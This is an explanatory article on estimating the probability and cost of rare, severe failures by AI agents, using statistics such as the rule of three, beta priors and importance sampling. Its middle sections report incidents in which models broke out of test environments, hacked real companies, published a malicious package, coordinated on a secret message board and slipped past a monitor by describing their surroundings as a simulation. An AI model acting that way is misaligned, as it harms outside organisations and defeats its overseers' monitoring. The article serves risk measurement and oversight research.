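# Estimating the Probability and Cost of Rare, Severe Failures by AI Agents

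## What the two numbers mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and deploying software. Most agent failures are minor and happen often enough to be counted. Some possible failures are severe and so rare that nobody may have seen one yet, and whoever decides how much freedom an agent gets has to weigh those too. Quantitative risk assessment does this by estimating the probability and cost of each possible failure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Regulators have started to want it for AI. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are expected to estimate systemic risks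 with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are.

A worked example from the Delegation Risk Framework shows the arithmetic at its simplest. The framework is a website about the risks of handing tasks to AI systems. Ozzie Gooen wrote most of it over a few days, with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Gooen imagines a research assistant with three AI components. One of them, the code deployer, puts code into production, meaning the live system that customers or staff depend on, and two things can go wrong with it:

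| Harm mode | Damage if it happens | Probability | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys malicious code | $1,000, 000 from a breach | 0.0001 | $100 |
| Deploys buggy code | $20,000 from downtime | 0.05 | $1,000 |

A harm mode is one specific way in which an agent's work can cause damage. Adding up the last column gives $1,100, or in the framework's notation:

Delegation Risk = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode)

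where Σ means "sum over all harm modes". The usual name for the result is expected loss, and it is an average. Over a very large number of repetitions, malicious code would cost $100 per repetition, though no single repetition costs $100: nearly all cost nothing, and about one in 10,000 costs a million. Gooen warns in the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site* page that the numbers are "illustrative, not validated", so the 0.0001 has no data behind it. The example is still worth taking apart, because any real assessment of this kind has the same two columns and the same places to go wrong.

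### What an average hides

If five security incidents cost $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $900,000, their mean (the total divided by five) is $200,000 and their median (the middle value) is $30,000. A percentile is like the median but can mark any point in the ranking. If the 95th percentile of a firm's incident costs is $1 million, then 95% of its incidents cost that much or less.

Analysts often describe lopsided quantities like these with a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows the bell curve. It suits quantities that could plausibly be several times larger or smaller than the central estimate. For example, a damage might have a median of $100,000, a 5th percentile of $10,000 and a 95th percentile of $1 million. The mean of a lognormal is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is about 1.4, so the mean is about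 $266,000. It is higher than the median because the high values are much further from the median in dollars than the low values are.

The $1,000,000 in Gooen's table must therefore be a mean for the product to be an expected loss. Someone who enters the cost of a typical breach has probably entered something closer to a median, which makes the product too low.

Even a correct mean leaves out a lot. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In an example from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* page, an employee who can write checks might make an unauthorized payment (probability 0.001, loss $50,000) or commit fraud (probability 0.0001, loss $500,000). Although each adds $50 to the expected loss, a firm with $200,000 in the bank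 would survive the payment but not the fraud.

Kaplan and Garrick instead define risk as a list of triplets: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The items on the list must not overlap, or the list would count the same event twice. One can plot the list as a curve showing the probability of losing at least a given amount. The code deployer's curve has two steps, 0.0501 for a loss of $20,000 or more and 0.0001 for a loss of $1 million or more. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, agrees that the expected value is not enough, at least for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extreme outcomes more weight than an average does.

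### Per what?

A probability of 0.0001 means little without a unit of exposure. It could be per deployment, per run of the agent, per month or per year. Gooen's table doesn't give one. The surrounding text suggests months, since it compares the research assistant's total of $1,770 with a budget of $2,000 a month. A comparison with nuclear plants on the same page also uses a yearly figure of about $8,000, which is twelve times $671, the total after Gooen adds a verifier. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* also uses the probability of each harm mode per month. But in the framework's *A Walk-Through*, about a courier carrying $1,000 in cash, the risk is $42.50 per delivery, and a code deployer is much like a courier because each deployment is a separate occasion for something to go wrong.

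The conversion between units is short. If each of *n* units carries the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then

expected number of events = *n* × *p*

probability of at least one event = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an agent that makes 20 deployments a month, and so 240 a year, the malicious-code row comes out like this:

| Reading of 0.0001 | Chance of at least one event in a year | Expected loss in a year |
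|---|---|---|
| Per year | 0.01% | $100 |
| Per month | 0.12% | $1,200 |
| Per deployment | 2.4% | $24,000 |

On the per-deployment reading, malicious code alone costs $2,000 a month, which is the whole budget. Buggy code costs $20,000 a month, ten times the budget. This reading puts a system that looked comfortably affordable far over budget, without changing any figure in the original table.

Budgets also need a unit. For an internal tool, the framework's *Quick Start* suggests $500 to $2,000 a month, while its *Quick Reference* suggests $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which is at least twice as much. By contrast, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which covers nine cyberattack scenarios, sets the unit by defining risk as expected annual impact. It multiplies how often attacks occur by how likely each is to succeed and the harm per success.

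The buggy-code row also shows how a probability differs from a rate. A rate is the average number of events per unit of exposure, so unlike a probability, it can exceed one. At 0.05 per deployment, the agent averages one buggy deployment a month, or twelve a year, yet the probability of at least one in a given month is 64%. For rare events the two are nearly equal (0.024 malicious deployments a year, against a 2.37% chance of at least one), so swapping them causes little error. Nuclear engineers still keep them separate. Idaho National Laboratory reports failure probabilities on demand separately from rates and fits a different type of distribution to each.

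The right unit depends on what causes the failures. If the agent itself occasionally goes wrong, doubling the number of deployments doubles the risk, so the deployment is the natural unit. If the failures come from outside attacks that happen a few times a year, time may be the better unit.

The later calculations use the example of a coding agent that makes 20 production deployments a month. Each deployment has an assumed 0.0001 probability of containing malicious code, which would cause a breach costing $1,000,000.

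### Chance and ignorance

The figure of 2.4% a year assumes a known rate, and nobody knows the rate. Paté-Cornell uses a die to explain the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and remains even for a person who knows every rate exactly, so someone who knows that the die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the chances themselves, as when someone suspects that the die is loaded. Evidence can reduce this second kind, for example the results of 600 throws.

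If the coding agent's rate is 0.0001, 97.6% of years pass without a malicious deployment, and further study cannot show which years those will be. If the rate is 0.001, the chance of at least one malicious deployment in a year is 21% and the expected annual loss is $240,000. At 0.00001, the figures are 0.24% and $2,400. Uncertainty about which rate is correct is epistemic, and for rare failures it is usually much larger than the uncertainty that would remain if the rate were known.

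Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what a long series of trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. Someone who does not know the frequency can assign a probability to each possible value, and the average of the values, weighted by those probabilities, is the probability for the next trial. The same 0.0001 can therefore express different opinions. Suppose one assessor thinks that every deployment has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being malicious. Another thinks that the agent is 99% likely to be harmless and 1% likely to have picked up a flaw in training that makes one deployment in 100 malicious. Both give 0.0001 for the next deployment, and both expect to lose $24,000 over the year, assuming that nobody stops the agent after a breach. But the first puts the chance of at least one breach in the year at 2.4%, and the second puts it at 0.9%, with two or three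 breaches likely if the agent is flawed. After a first breach, the first assessor would call it bad luck and stay at 0.0001, while the second would know that the agent is flawed and move to 0.01.

The percentiles in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* mostly show how unsure the user is about the average monthly cost, which is easy to confuse with how much the cost varies from month to month. Its example has three harm modes and gives a mean of $222 a month, a median of $166, a 5th percentile of $58 and a 95th of $557. Gooen describes the median as closer to a "typical" month and the 95th percentile as a one-in-20 month, but the calculator multiplies an uncertain probability by an uncertain damage and never simulates whether the event happens. With monthly probabilities of 5%, 1% and 8%, about 87% of months, including the typical one, would cost nothing if the three harms are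 independent.

### Wording the event

Even with a unit, the number is hard to use unless two people reading the same records would count the same cases. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) say that the standard quantitative measures can score a forecast only if the event is defined clearly enough to settle whether it occurred. Decision analysts have a related check, the clarity test. A definition passes if someone who knew every past and future fact, but had no judgment, could say whether the event happened without asking what the words mean.

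"Deploys malicious code" fails the test, and on Gooen's own figures its probability can vary by a factor of 21 depending on which failures are counted. The framework's *Risk Decomposition* divides the same code deployer's failures into accidents and "defection", where the system in effect pursues something other than its principal's interests. It splits the $1 million breach into two rows, one by error and one intentional, at 0.00005 each, and adds a row for "deploys subtly malicious code" at 0.001 and $20,000. The total is still $1,100. But an assessor who counts only intentional breaches gets 0.00005, while one who counts everything intentionally malicious gets 0.00105. The framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator* associates 0.0001 with a different cause, describing it as "Very rare, needs adversary" and giving a targeted attack as its example.

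Intent is the hardest of these to establish from records. Logs show what code does, but not whether an agent that leaves a vulnerability did so by mistake or on purpose. It is safer to define the event by what the code does. Code counts as malicious if it gives someone unauthorized access, sends data out, destroys data or disables a safeguard, and does so through something added that the task did not require. Under this definition, a forgotten access check is a bug and a hidden administrator account is malicious, whatever the agent intended. Assessors will still disagree about some cases, but far fewer.

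An outsider can also steer an agent by planting instructions in a web page or bug report that the agent reads. A firm estimating its losses should include these cases, since a breach costs the same whether or not an outsider caused it. It should count them separately when comparing two models' own tendencies, because the number of cases depends on how many people are attacking.

The definition of the failure must also specify how far the code has to get, because a reviewer may stop it before it goes live. Counting every attempt gives more events to learn from, but the $1 million is the damage from code that reached production. If only one attempt in five reached production and caused that damage, and the others cost nothing, the average loss per attempt would be $200,000. Multiplying the probability of an attempt by $1 million would then overstate the expected loss fivefold.

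For the coding agent, the event is a deployment that puts malicious code into production. Code counts as malicious based on what it does, regardless of whether the agent produced it unprompted or an outsider steered the agent into producing it. Each deployment counts at most once, under the date it went live, even if nobody finds the code until a year later.

### Why waiting and counting fails

Such events are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them over time, as we do with car accidents. At a probability of 0.0001 per deployment and 20 deployments a month, the average wait for one event is about 42 years, and a steady estimate would take several events. Developers replace the models inside these agents within months. A year without an incident is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent ten times as dangerous would still have a 79% chance of achieving it. Paté-Cornell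 recalls that several near misses preceded the 2010 disaster at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the crew hoped that, because no catastrophe had happened yet, none would happen on their watch.

Counting also requires a list of things to count. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance the ways a system fails, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended surroundings. Critics raised a similar objection to reactor studies, and Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability like any other, from the evidence that none of them has happened so far. Jackson and colleagues describe a different approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), where assessors trace paths from a system's characteristics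 to the harms that could follow, place each risk in a band, and write down their assumptions, instead of deriving a single probability from past failures.

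## Estimating the probability by counting runs

Counting runs is more practical than counting years. The coding agent makes only 240 deployments a year, but its developer can run the same agent on tens of thousands of test tasks or pool the records of many customers. Most of these records will contain no severe failure, but a record without one is still evidence about the failure rate, and it is the easiest case to work out.

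### A clean record

Suppose an agent completes *n* runs and none of them produces malicious code. If each run has the same probability *p* of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely the record becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, near enough. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

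*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a rate below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean runs (29,956 without the approximation), which is 125 years of the coding agent's deployments. A single clean year gives an upper bound of 1.2% per deployment, more than a hundred times the assumed rate. At 1.2%, the agent would cause about three breaches a year, costing $3 million. A clean record of any length gives an upper bound equivalent to an average of about three events in the next record of the same length.

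The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. It would be 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, where the same claim would need 46,000 clean runs.

The bound means that an agent with a rate of 0.0001 or more would get through 30,000 runs without an event at most one time in 20. It is not a best estimate, since a rate of zero fits a clean record best. It also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower than 0.0001, because that probability depends on what one believed before the test. Even an agent with a rate of 0.00001, ten times lower than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of failing the test by having at least one event in 30,000 runs.

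### One event, or a few

Once events have occurred, the estimate has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit is usually set at the rate where the observed number of events or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit at the rate where the observed number or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The rates in between form a 95% interval, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial formula directly. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, relies on a bell curve and is unreliable for small counts. With one event, for example, it gives a lower limit below zero.

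For rare events, the limits depend almost entirely on how many events there were. Dividing the figures below by the number of runs gives the interval for the rate.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the average number of events |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |

(The top row has 3.7 instead of the rule of three's 3 because the interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end, while the rule leaves 5%.) One event in 30,000 runs gives an estimate of 0.000033, with an interval from 0.0000008 to 0.00019. The upper end is 220 times the lower. With six events, the ratio falls to about six, so the first few failures greatly reduce the relative uncertainty, though most firms would rather avoid them.

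### Adding a prior opinion

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before seeing the runs. For a probability, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written beta(*a*, *b*), which acts like an earlier record of *a* events and *b* clean runs. After *k* events in *n* new runs it becomes beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and its mean is

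(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

which is the updated probability for the next run.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors* page lists beta priors for different types of software. For defection (intentional misbehavior), it assigns beta(2, 200) to general language models and beta(8, 50) to agents that plan and act. The agent prior, which the page labels speculative, has a mean of 13.8%, equivalent to having already seen eight defections in 58 runs.

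The table compares these two with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and with beta(1, 9999), whose mean is 0.0001, the value used in the worked example.

| Prior | Mean before any runs | After 240 clean runs | After 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0041 | 0.000033 |
| Language model, beta(2, 200) | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.000066 |
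| Agent, beta(8, 50) | 0.138 | 0.027 | 0.00027 |
| Worked example, beta(1, 9999) | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 0.000025 |

After a year of the coding agent's deployments, the estimates still differ by a factor of 275, so they mostly reflect the prior. Even after 30,000 clean runs, the agent prior gives eight times the probability that the uniform prior gives. This is because the mean is close to *a*/*n* when there are no events and *n* is large, and the assessor chose *a*. More clean runs lower every estimate in the last column but hardly change the ratios between the estimates from the first three priors.

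The 13.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 0.0001 probability that the same framework gives for deploying malicious code. The two events differ, since an agent can defect in many ways that fall short of a million-dollar breach, but the framework's *Risk Decomposition* gives the code deployer a total of only 0.00105 for all intentionally malicious behavior, which is still 130 times lower than 13.8%. If the 13.8% applied to each deployment, the coding agent would defect 33 times a year. Someone who started from that prior would need about 80,000 clean runs before the mean fell to 0.0001, which the framework simply assumes on another page.

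On the same page, Delegation Risk Framework lists the updating formula among its "modifiers" and calls it a track record multiplier, but the formula already gives the updated probability. A user who multiplied the agent prior's mean by the formula's result after 30,000 clean runs would get 0.000037, one-seventh of the correct value.

A beta prior may also have the wrong shape. The assessor described earlier thinks the agent is 99% likely to be harmless and 1% likely to have a flaw that makes one deployment in 100 malicious. A flawed agent has only a 9% chance of a clean year, so one clean year cuts this assessor's probability that the next deployment will be malicious from 0.0001 to about 0.000009. The beta(1, 9999) prior starts from the same 0.0001 and barely moves. A few hundred runs can be quite informative about whether a particular model has a particular flaw, but they provide little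 information about a small, steady rate.

### Six runs in 141,006

Real counts of severe failures by AI agents became available in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

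All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model got into a different company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

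In the remaining run, which most resembles the coding agent's failure, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

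Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, found in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then ran a filter over about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

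These counts give the following rates. On this scale, the coding agent's assumed 0.0001 is 100 per million.

| What counts as an event | Events | Runs searched | Rate per million runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run that reached a real organization's systems | 6 | 141,006 | 43 | 16 to 93 |
| An incident | 3 | 141,006 | 21 | 4.4 to 62 |
| A malicious package | 1 | 141,006 | 7.1 | 0.18 to 40 |
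| A run that reached a real organization's systems | 7 | 481 million | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.030 |
| An incident | 4 | 481 million | 0.0083 | 0.002 to 0.021 |
| A malicious package | 1 | 481 million | 0.0021 | 0.00005 to 0.012 |

The choice of denominator changes the package rate by a factor of 3,400, far more than the factor of six or seven from changing the event. The two intervals for the package rate don't overlap, since each accounts for chance in the number of events but not for uncertainty about which runs to count. If the coding agent's rate per deployment equaled the package rate, its expected loss would be $1,700 a year with the smaller denominator and 50 cents with the larger one.

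A run belongs in the denominator only if the failure could have happened in it. By that standard, 481 million is far too large, because it includes training episodes, logs of subordinate agents and tests unrelated to hacking, many of which gave the model no way to affect a real system. Even 141,006 is probably too large. CyberScoop reported that Irregular, the company that built the exercises, said only "a few interactions" had unintended internet access. If, hypothetically, 1,000 runs had that access, six runs with a failure would be a rate of 0.6%.

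Only one result comes from runs in which the internet connection was certainly open. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled access when it gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with an exact interval of 10% to 36%). This figure covers a wider range of actions than Anthropic's count, so the two are not strictly comparable. Published counts of broadly similar behavior now support estimates from about one run in five to one in 69 million.

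The coding agent can put code into production every time it runs, so the higher rates have the right kind of denominator for it, though they have other problems, discussed below.

Whether the package should count at all is also debatable. Under the definition given earlier, malicious code does harm through something the task did not require. Here the task was to break into a (simulated) company, and Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was an intended solution. Excluding the package would leave no events in 141,006 runs, which lowers the upper bound only from 34 to 21 per million.

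### Runs that fail together

The formulas assume that runs are independent, and Anthropic's six runs were not. Four of them hit the same company because the exercise's fictional target shared its name. Counting incidents instead of runs removes this duplication, but all four incidents took place in exercises from the same supplier, Irregular, and involved the same kind of configuration mistake. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular. The three developers' incidents may therefore reflect one supplier's test environments more than how often models in general compromise outside organizations.

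In OpenAI's case the clustering was extreme. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack on site. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. This could be counted as 700 failures or as one. An interval calculated from 700 failures would look very precise, but another agent in the same group adds almost no information about whether a different group would attack.

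Clustering also weakens clean records, where it is harder to notice. Suppose that 30,000 clean runs consist of 300 tasks repeated 100 times each. If an agent always did the same thing on the same task, the repeats would add nothing, leaving 300 independent observations and an upper bound of 1% instead of 0.01%. Usually the truth lies in between. Survey statisticians approximate it with

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

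where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ (rho) measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Even with ρ at 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750, and the upper bound rises to 0.0011. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more from new tasks than from repeats of the old ones.

### Failures nobody noticed

A record can also look clean because nobody caught the failures in it. Let *d* be the share of failures that the reviewers or monitors detect. The probability of a *detected* failure in a run is then *p* × *d*, and this product is what the clean record limits. The upper bound on *p* itself becomes

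*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If monitors catch half of all failures, 30,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.0002 on the failure probability, and a bound of 0.0001 would take 60,000 such runs. If monitors catch only one failure in ten, the same 30,000 runs support a bound of 0.001, and a bound of 0.0001 would take 300,000.

*d* is hard to estimate. A developer can plant known failures in the records and count how many the monitor flags. Anthropic did something close to this when it ran one of its monitors over the three incidents from July, and the monitor would have flagged two of them. The exact interval for two out of three is 9% to 99%, so on this evidence the correction could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of ten.

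The incident the monitor would have missed was the malicious package. Mythos 5's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor, itself a language model, to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A single *d* for all failures would hide the fact that detection was poorest for the failure most like the coding agent's.

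The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. A scan that detects less than 47% of incidents would find all four less than 5% of the time, so this suggests the correction for missed incidents is at most about a factor of two.

That is probably too optimistic, because Anthropic already knew about those four cases, and undiscovered cases are likely to be harder to find. The filter also looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a harmful change inside a private code base.

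People outside the developer do not reliably catch failures that the developer misses. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that agents were trading notes on a secret message board, and missed a second breakout two days after cleaning up the first. The records may also be false, as noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

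Public counts also miss incidents that were detected but never disclosed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, on the grounds that the event resembled others it had already shared. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but nobody knows how many runs they came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The list is also incomplete. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. None of the listed agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, which is mildly reassuring, but an agent that did so would be unlikely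 to appear on the list.

### Tests unlike ordinary work

Even a complete count applies only to the conditions of the runs. Anthropic's incidents came from exercises in which the model was told to attack something, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use and found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A firm that applied the 21% from the British tests to routine deployments would almost certainly overestimate its risk.

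Tests can also underestimate the probability of a failure by leaving out the circumstances that cause it. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. If a failure occurs only when both conditions are present, three million clean runs without that combination are no better evidence about its probability than 30,000. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

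OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had found no cases of the highest severity in tens of millions of agent trajectories (records of an agent's work from start to finish). By the rule of three, ten million trajectories without such a case would put the rate below one in three million. That summer, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), break-ins by its agents into its own systems. These incidents arose in security tests, whereas the bound would apply only to the same models doing the same kind of work as in the original sample.

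A firm can make its tests more like real use by drawing tasks at random from the work it gives the agent and running them with the same tools, permissions and safeguards. The sample will still miss circumstances that have not come up yet.

### Models that change

The remaining assumption is that *p* stays the same, but it can change abruptly with a new model. Anthropic gave several models simulated tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model's actions. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the two models would give an estimate of about 30%, which is wrong for both. METR (2026) published its evaluations of Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so two new versions arrived in about five months.

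The newer model did better here, but an assessor cannot assume that will always happen. When Anthropic re-created the capture-the-flag incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more often than any older model tested. A clean record from one of those older models would have made Mythos 5 seem safer than it was.

Old runs probably still provide some evidence about the current model, since successive models share much of their training and many of their safeguards. One compromise is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If that fraction is a tenth, 30,000 clean runs of the previous model count as 3,000 of the current one and support an upper bound of 0.001. But the choice of a tenth is a judgment, and the old runs can't be used to check it.

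Replacing models limits a single firm's evidence more than anything else does. Even if the firm changes models only once every five months, the coding agent makes only about 100 deployments with each. If no failures are observed in those 100 deployments, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, about 300 times the assumed rate, before correcting for failures that nobody noticed.

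## Estimating rates too low to observe

Counting failures treats all runs without a failure alike, although an agent may come much closer to failing in some than in others. Three methods use these differences to estimate failure rates too low to observe in a test. Extreme value extrapolation projects from the riskiest inputs in a test to riskier ones that the test did not include. Importance sampling deliberately makes the failure common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation-based estimation uses the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers have tried all three on language models, but mostly on single harmful answers and hardly at all on agents.

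### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. If a model gives dangerous instructions in two of 1,000 answers to a query, the estimate for that query is 0.002. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion would both look safe in an ordinary test, but the first produces the behavior 1,000 times as often.

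The failure rate per run is the average elicitation probability over all queries. A few very risky queries may account for most of that average, and a small test will probably miss them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives a way to estimate how risky the missed queries are.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls nearly linearly at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. A straight line means that −ln *p*, for the highest *p* expected among the queries, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

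Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the tenth highest is one in 100 million (10⁻⁸). These represent the riskiest query in 1,000 and the riskiest in 100. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor three more times. (A real fit would use all ten values instead of two.)

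| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.003 |

The riskiest query in a million would produce the failure 0.3% of the time, about 3,000 times as often as the riskiest query in the test. If the million queries follow this line and each runs once, the expected number of failures is about 0.025, or 25 per billion runs. The riskiest 1,000 queries account for about 95% of that. The average over the 1,000 tested queries is only 1.7 per billion, so even with perfect measurements of every tested query, their average would be too low by a factor of 15.

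The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the test results. If the tenth-highest value were three in 100 million instead of one, the line would be flatter, and the forecast for the riskiest query in a million would fall from 0.3% to less than 0.1%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal-type curve to all the queries.

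A firm would care more about the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries. Forecasts of that chance for up to 500,000 queries, based on a test of 1,000, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. That is poor by most standards, but still useful when the alternative is to rely on 1,000 queries without a failure, a result consistent with any rate from zero to 0.003. The toy forecast extrapolates from 1,000 queries to a million, about as far as Jones and colleagues tested.

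Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, a method that would not work for the coding agent because malicious code has no fixed wording. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), so multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives its exact probability, even if it would appear only once in a billion samples. When Jones and colleagues instead looked for any answer containing a telltale keyword, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query. The forecasts remained accurate, but 500 samples cannot distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of one in a million from a harmless one.

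The forecast assumes that the untested queries continue the pattern of the riskiest tested ones. An assessor can partly check this assumption, which is doubtful if the ten highest scores bend away from a straight line, if dropping the highest one changes the forecast a lot, or if a forecast from the first 1,000 queries is wrong about the next 10,000. But if a flaw from training makes the agent fail whenever it meets a phrase that occurs in one task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, and the other tasks' scores would contain no trace of the flaw. Jones and colleagues also kept the type of query the same in the test and the forecast, whereas real users and attackers change what they ask.

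### Making the failure common

Importance sampling starts with an altered version of the model that fails often. The tester samples from the altered version and gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the output under the original model / probability of the output under the altered model

The estimated rate for the original model is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of samples. Suppose 1,000 samples from the altered model contain 100 failures with an average weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of one in a million. If the weights are all about equal, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million samples to be as precise.

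Uneven weights can destroy this advantage. Suppose 99 of the 100 failures have a weight of 0.000001 and the last one has a weight of 0.0009. The estimate is still about one in a million, but 90% of it comes from a single sample. Another batch of 1,000 without such an output would give an estimate of about one in 10 million. The estimates are right on average over many batches, but a typical one is too low and an occasional one is much too high.

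In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They first showed that checking only one answer per request misses much of the risk. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of requests got at least one harmful answer.

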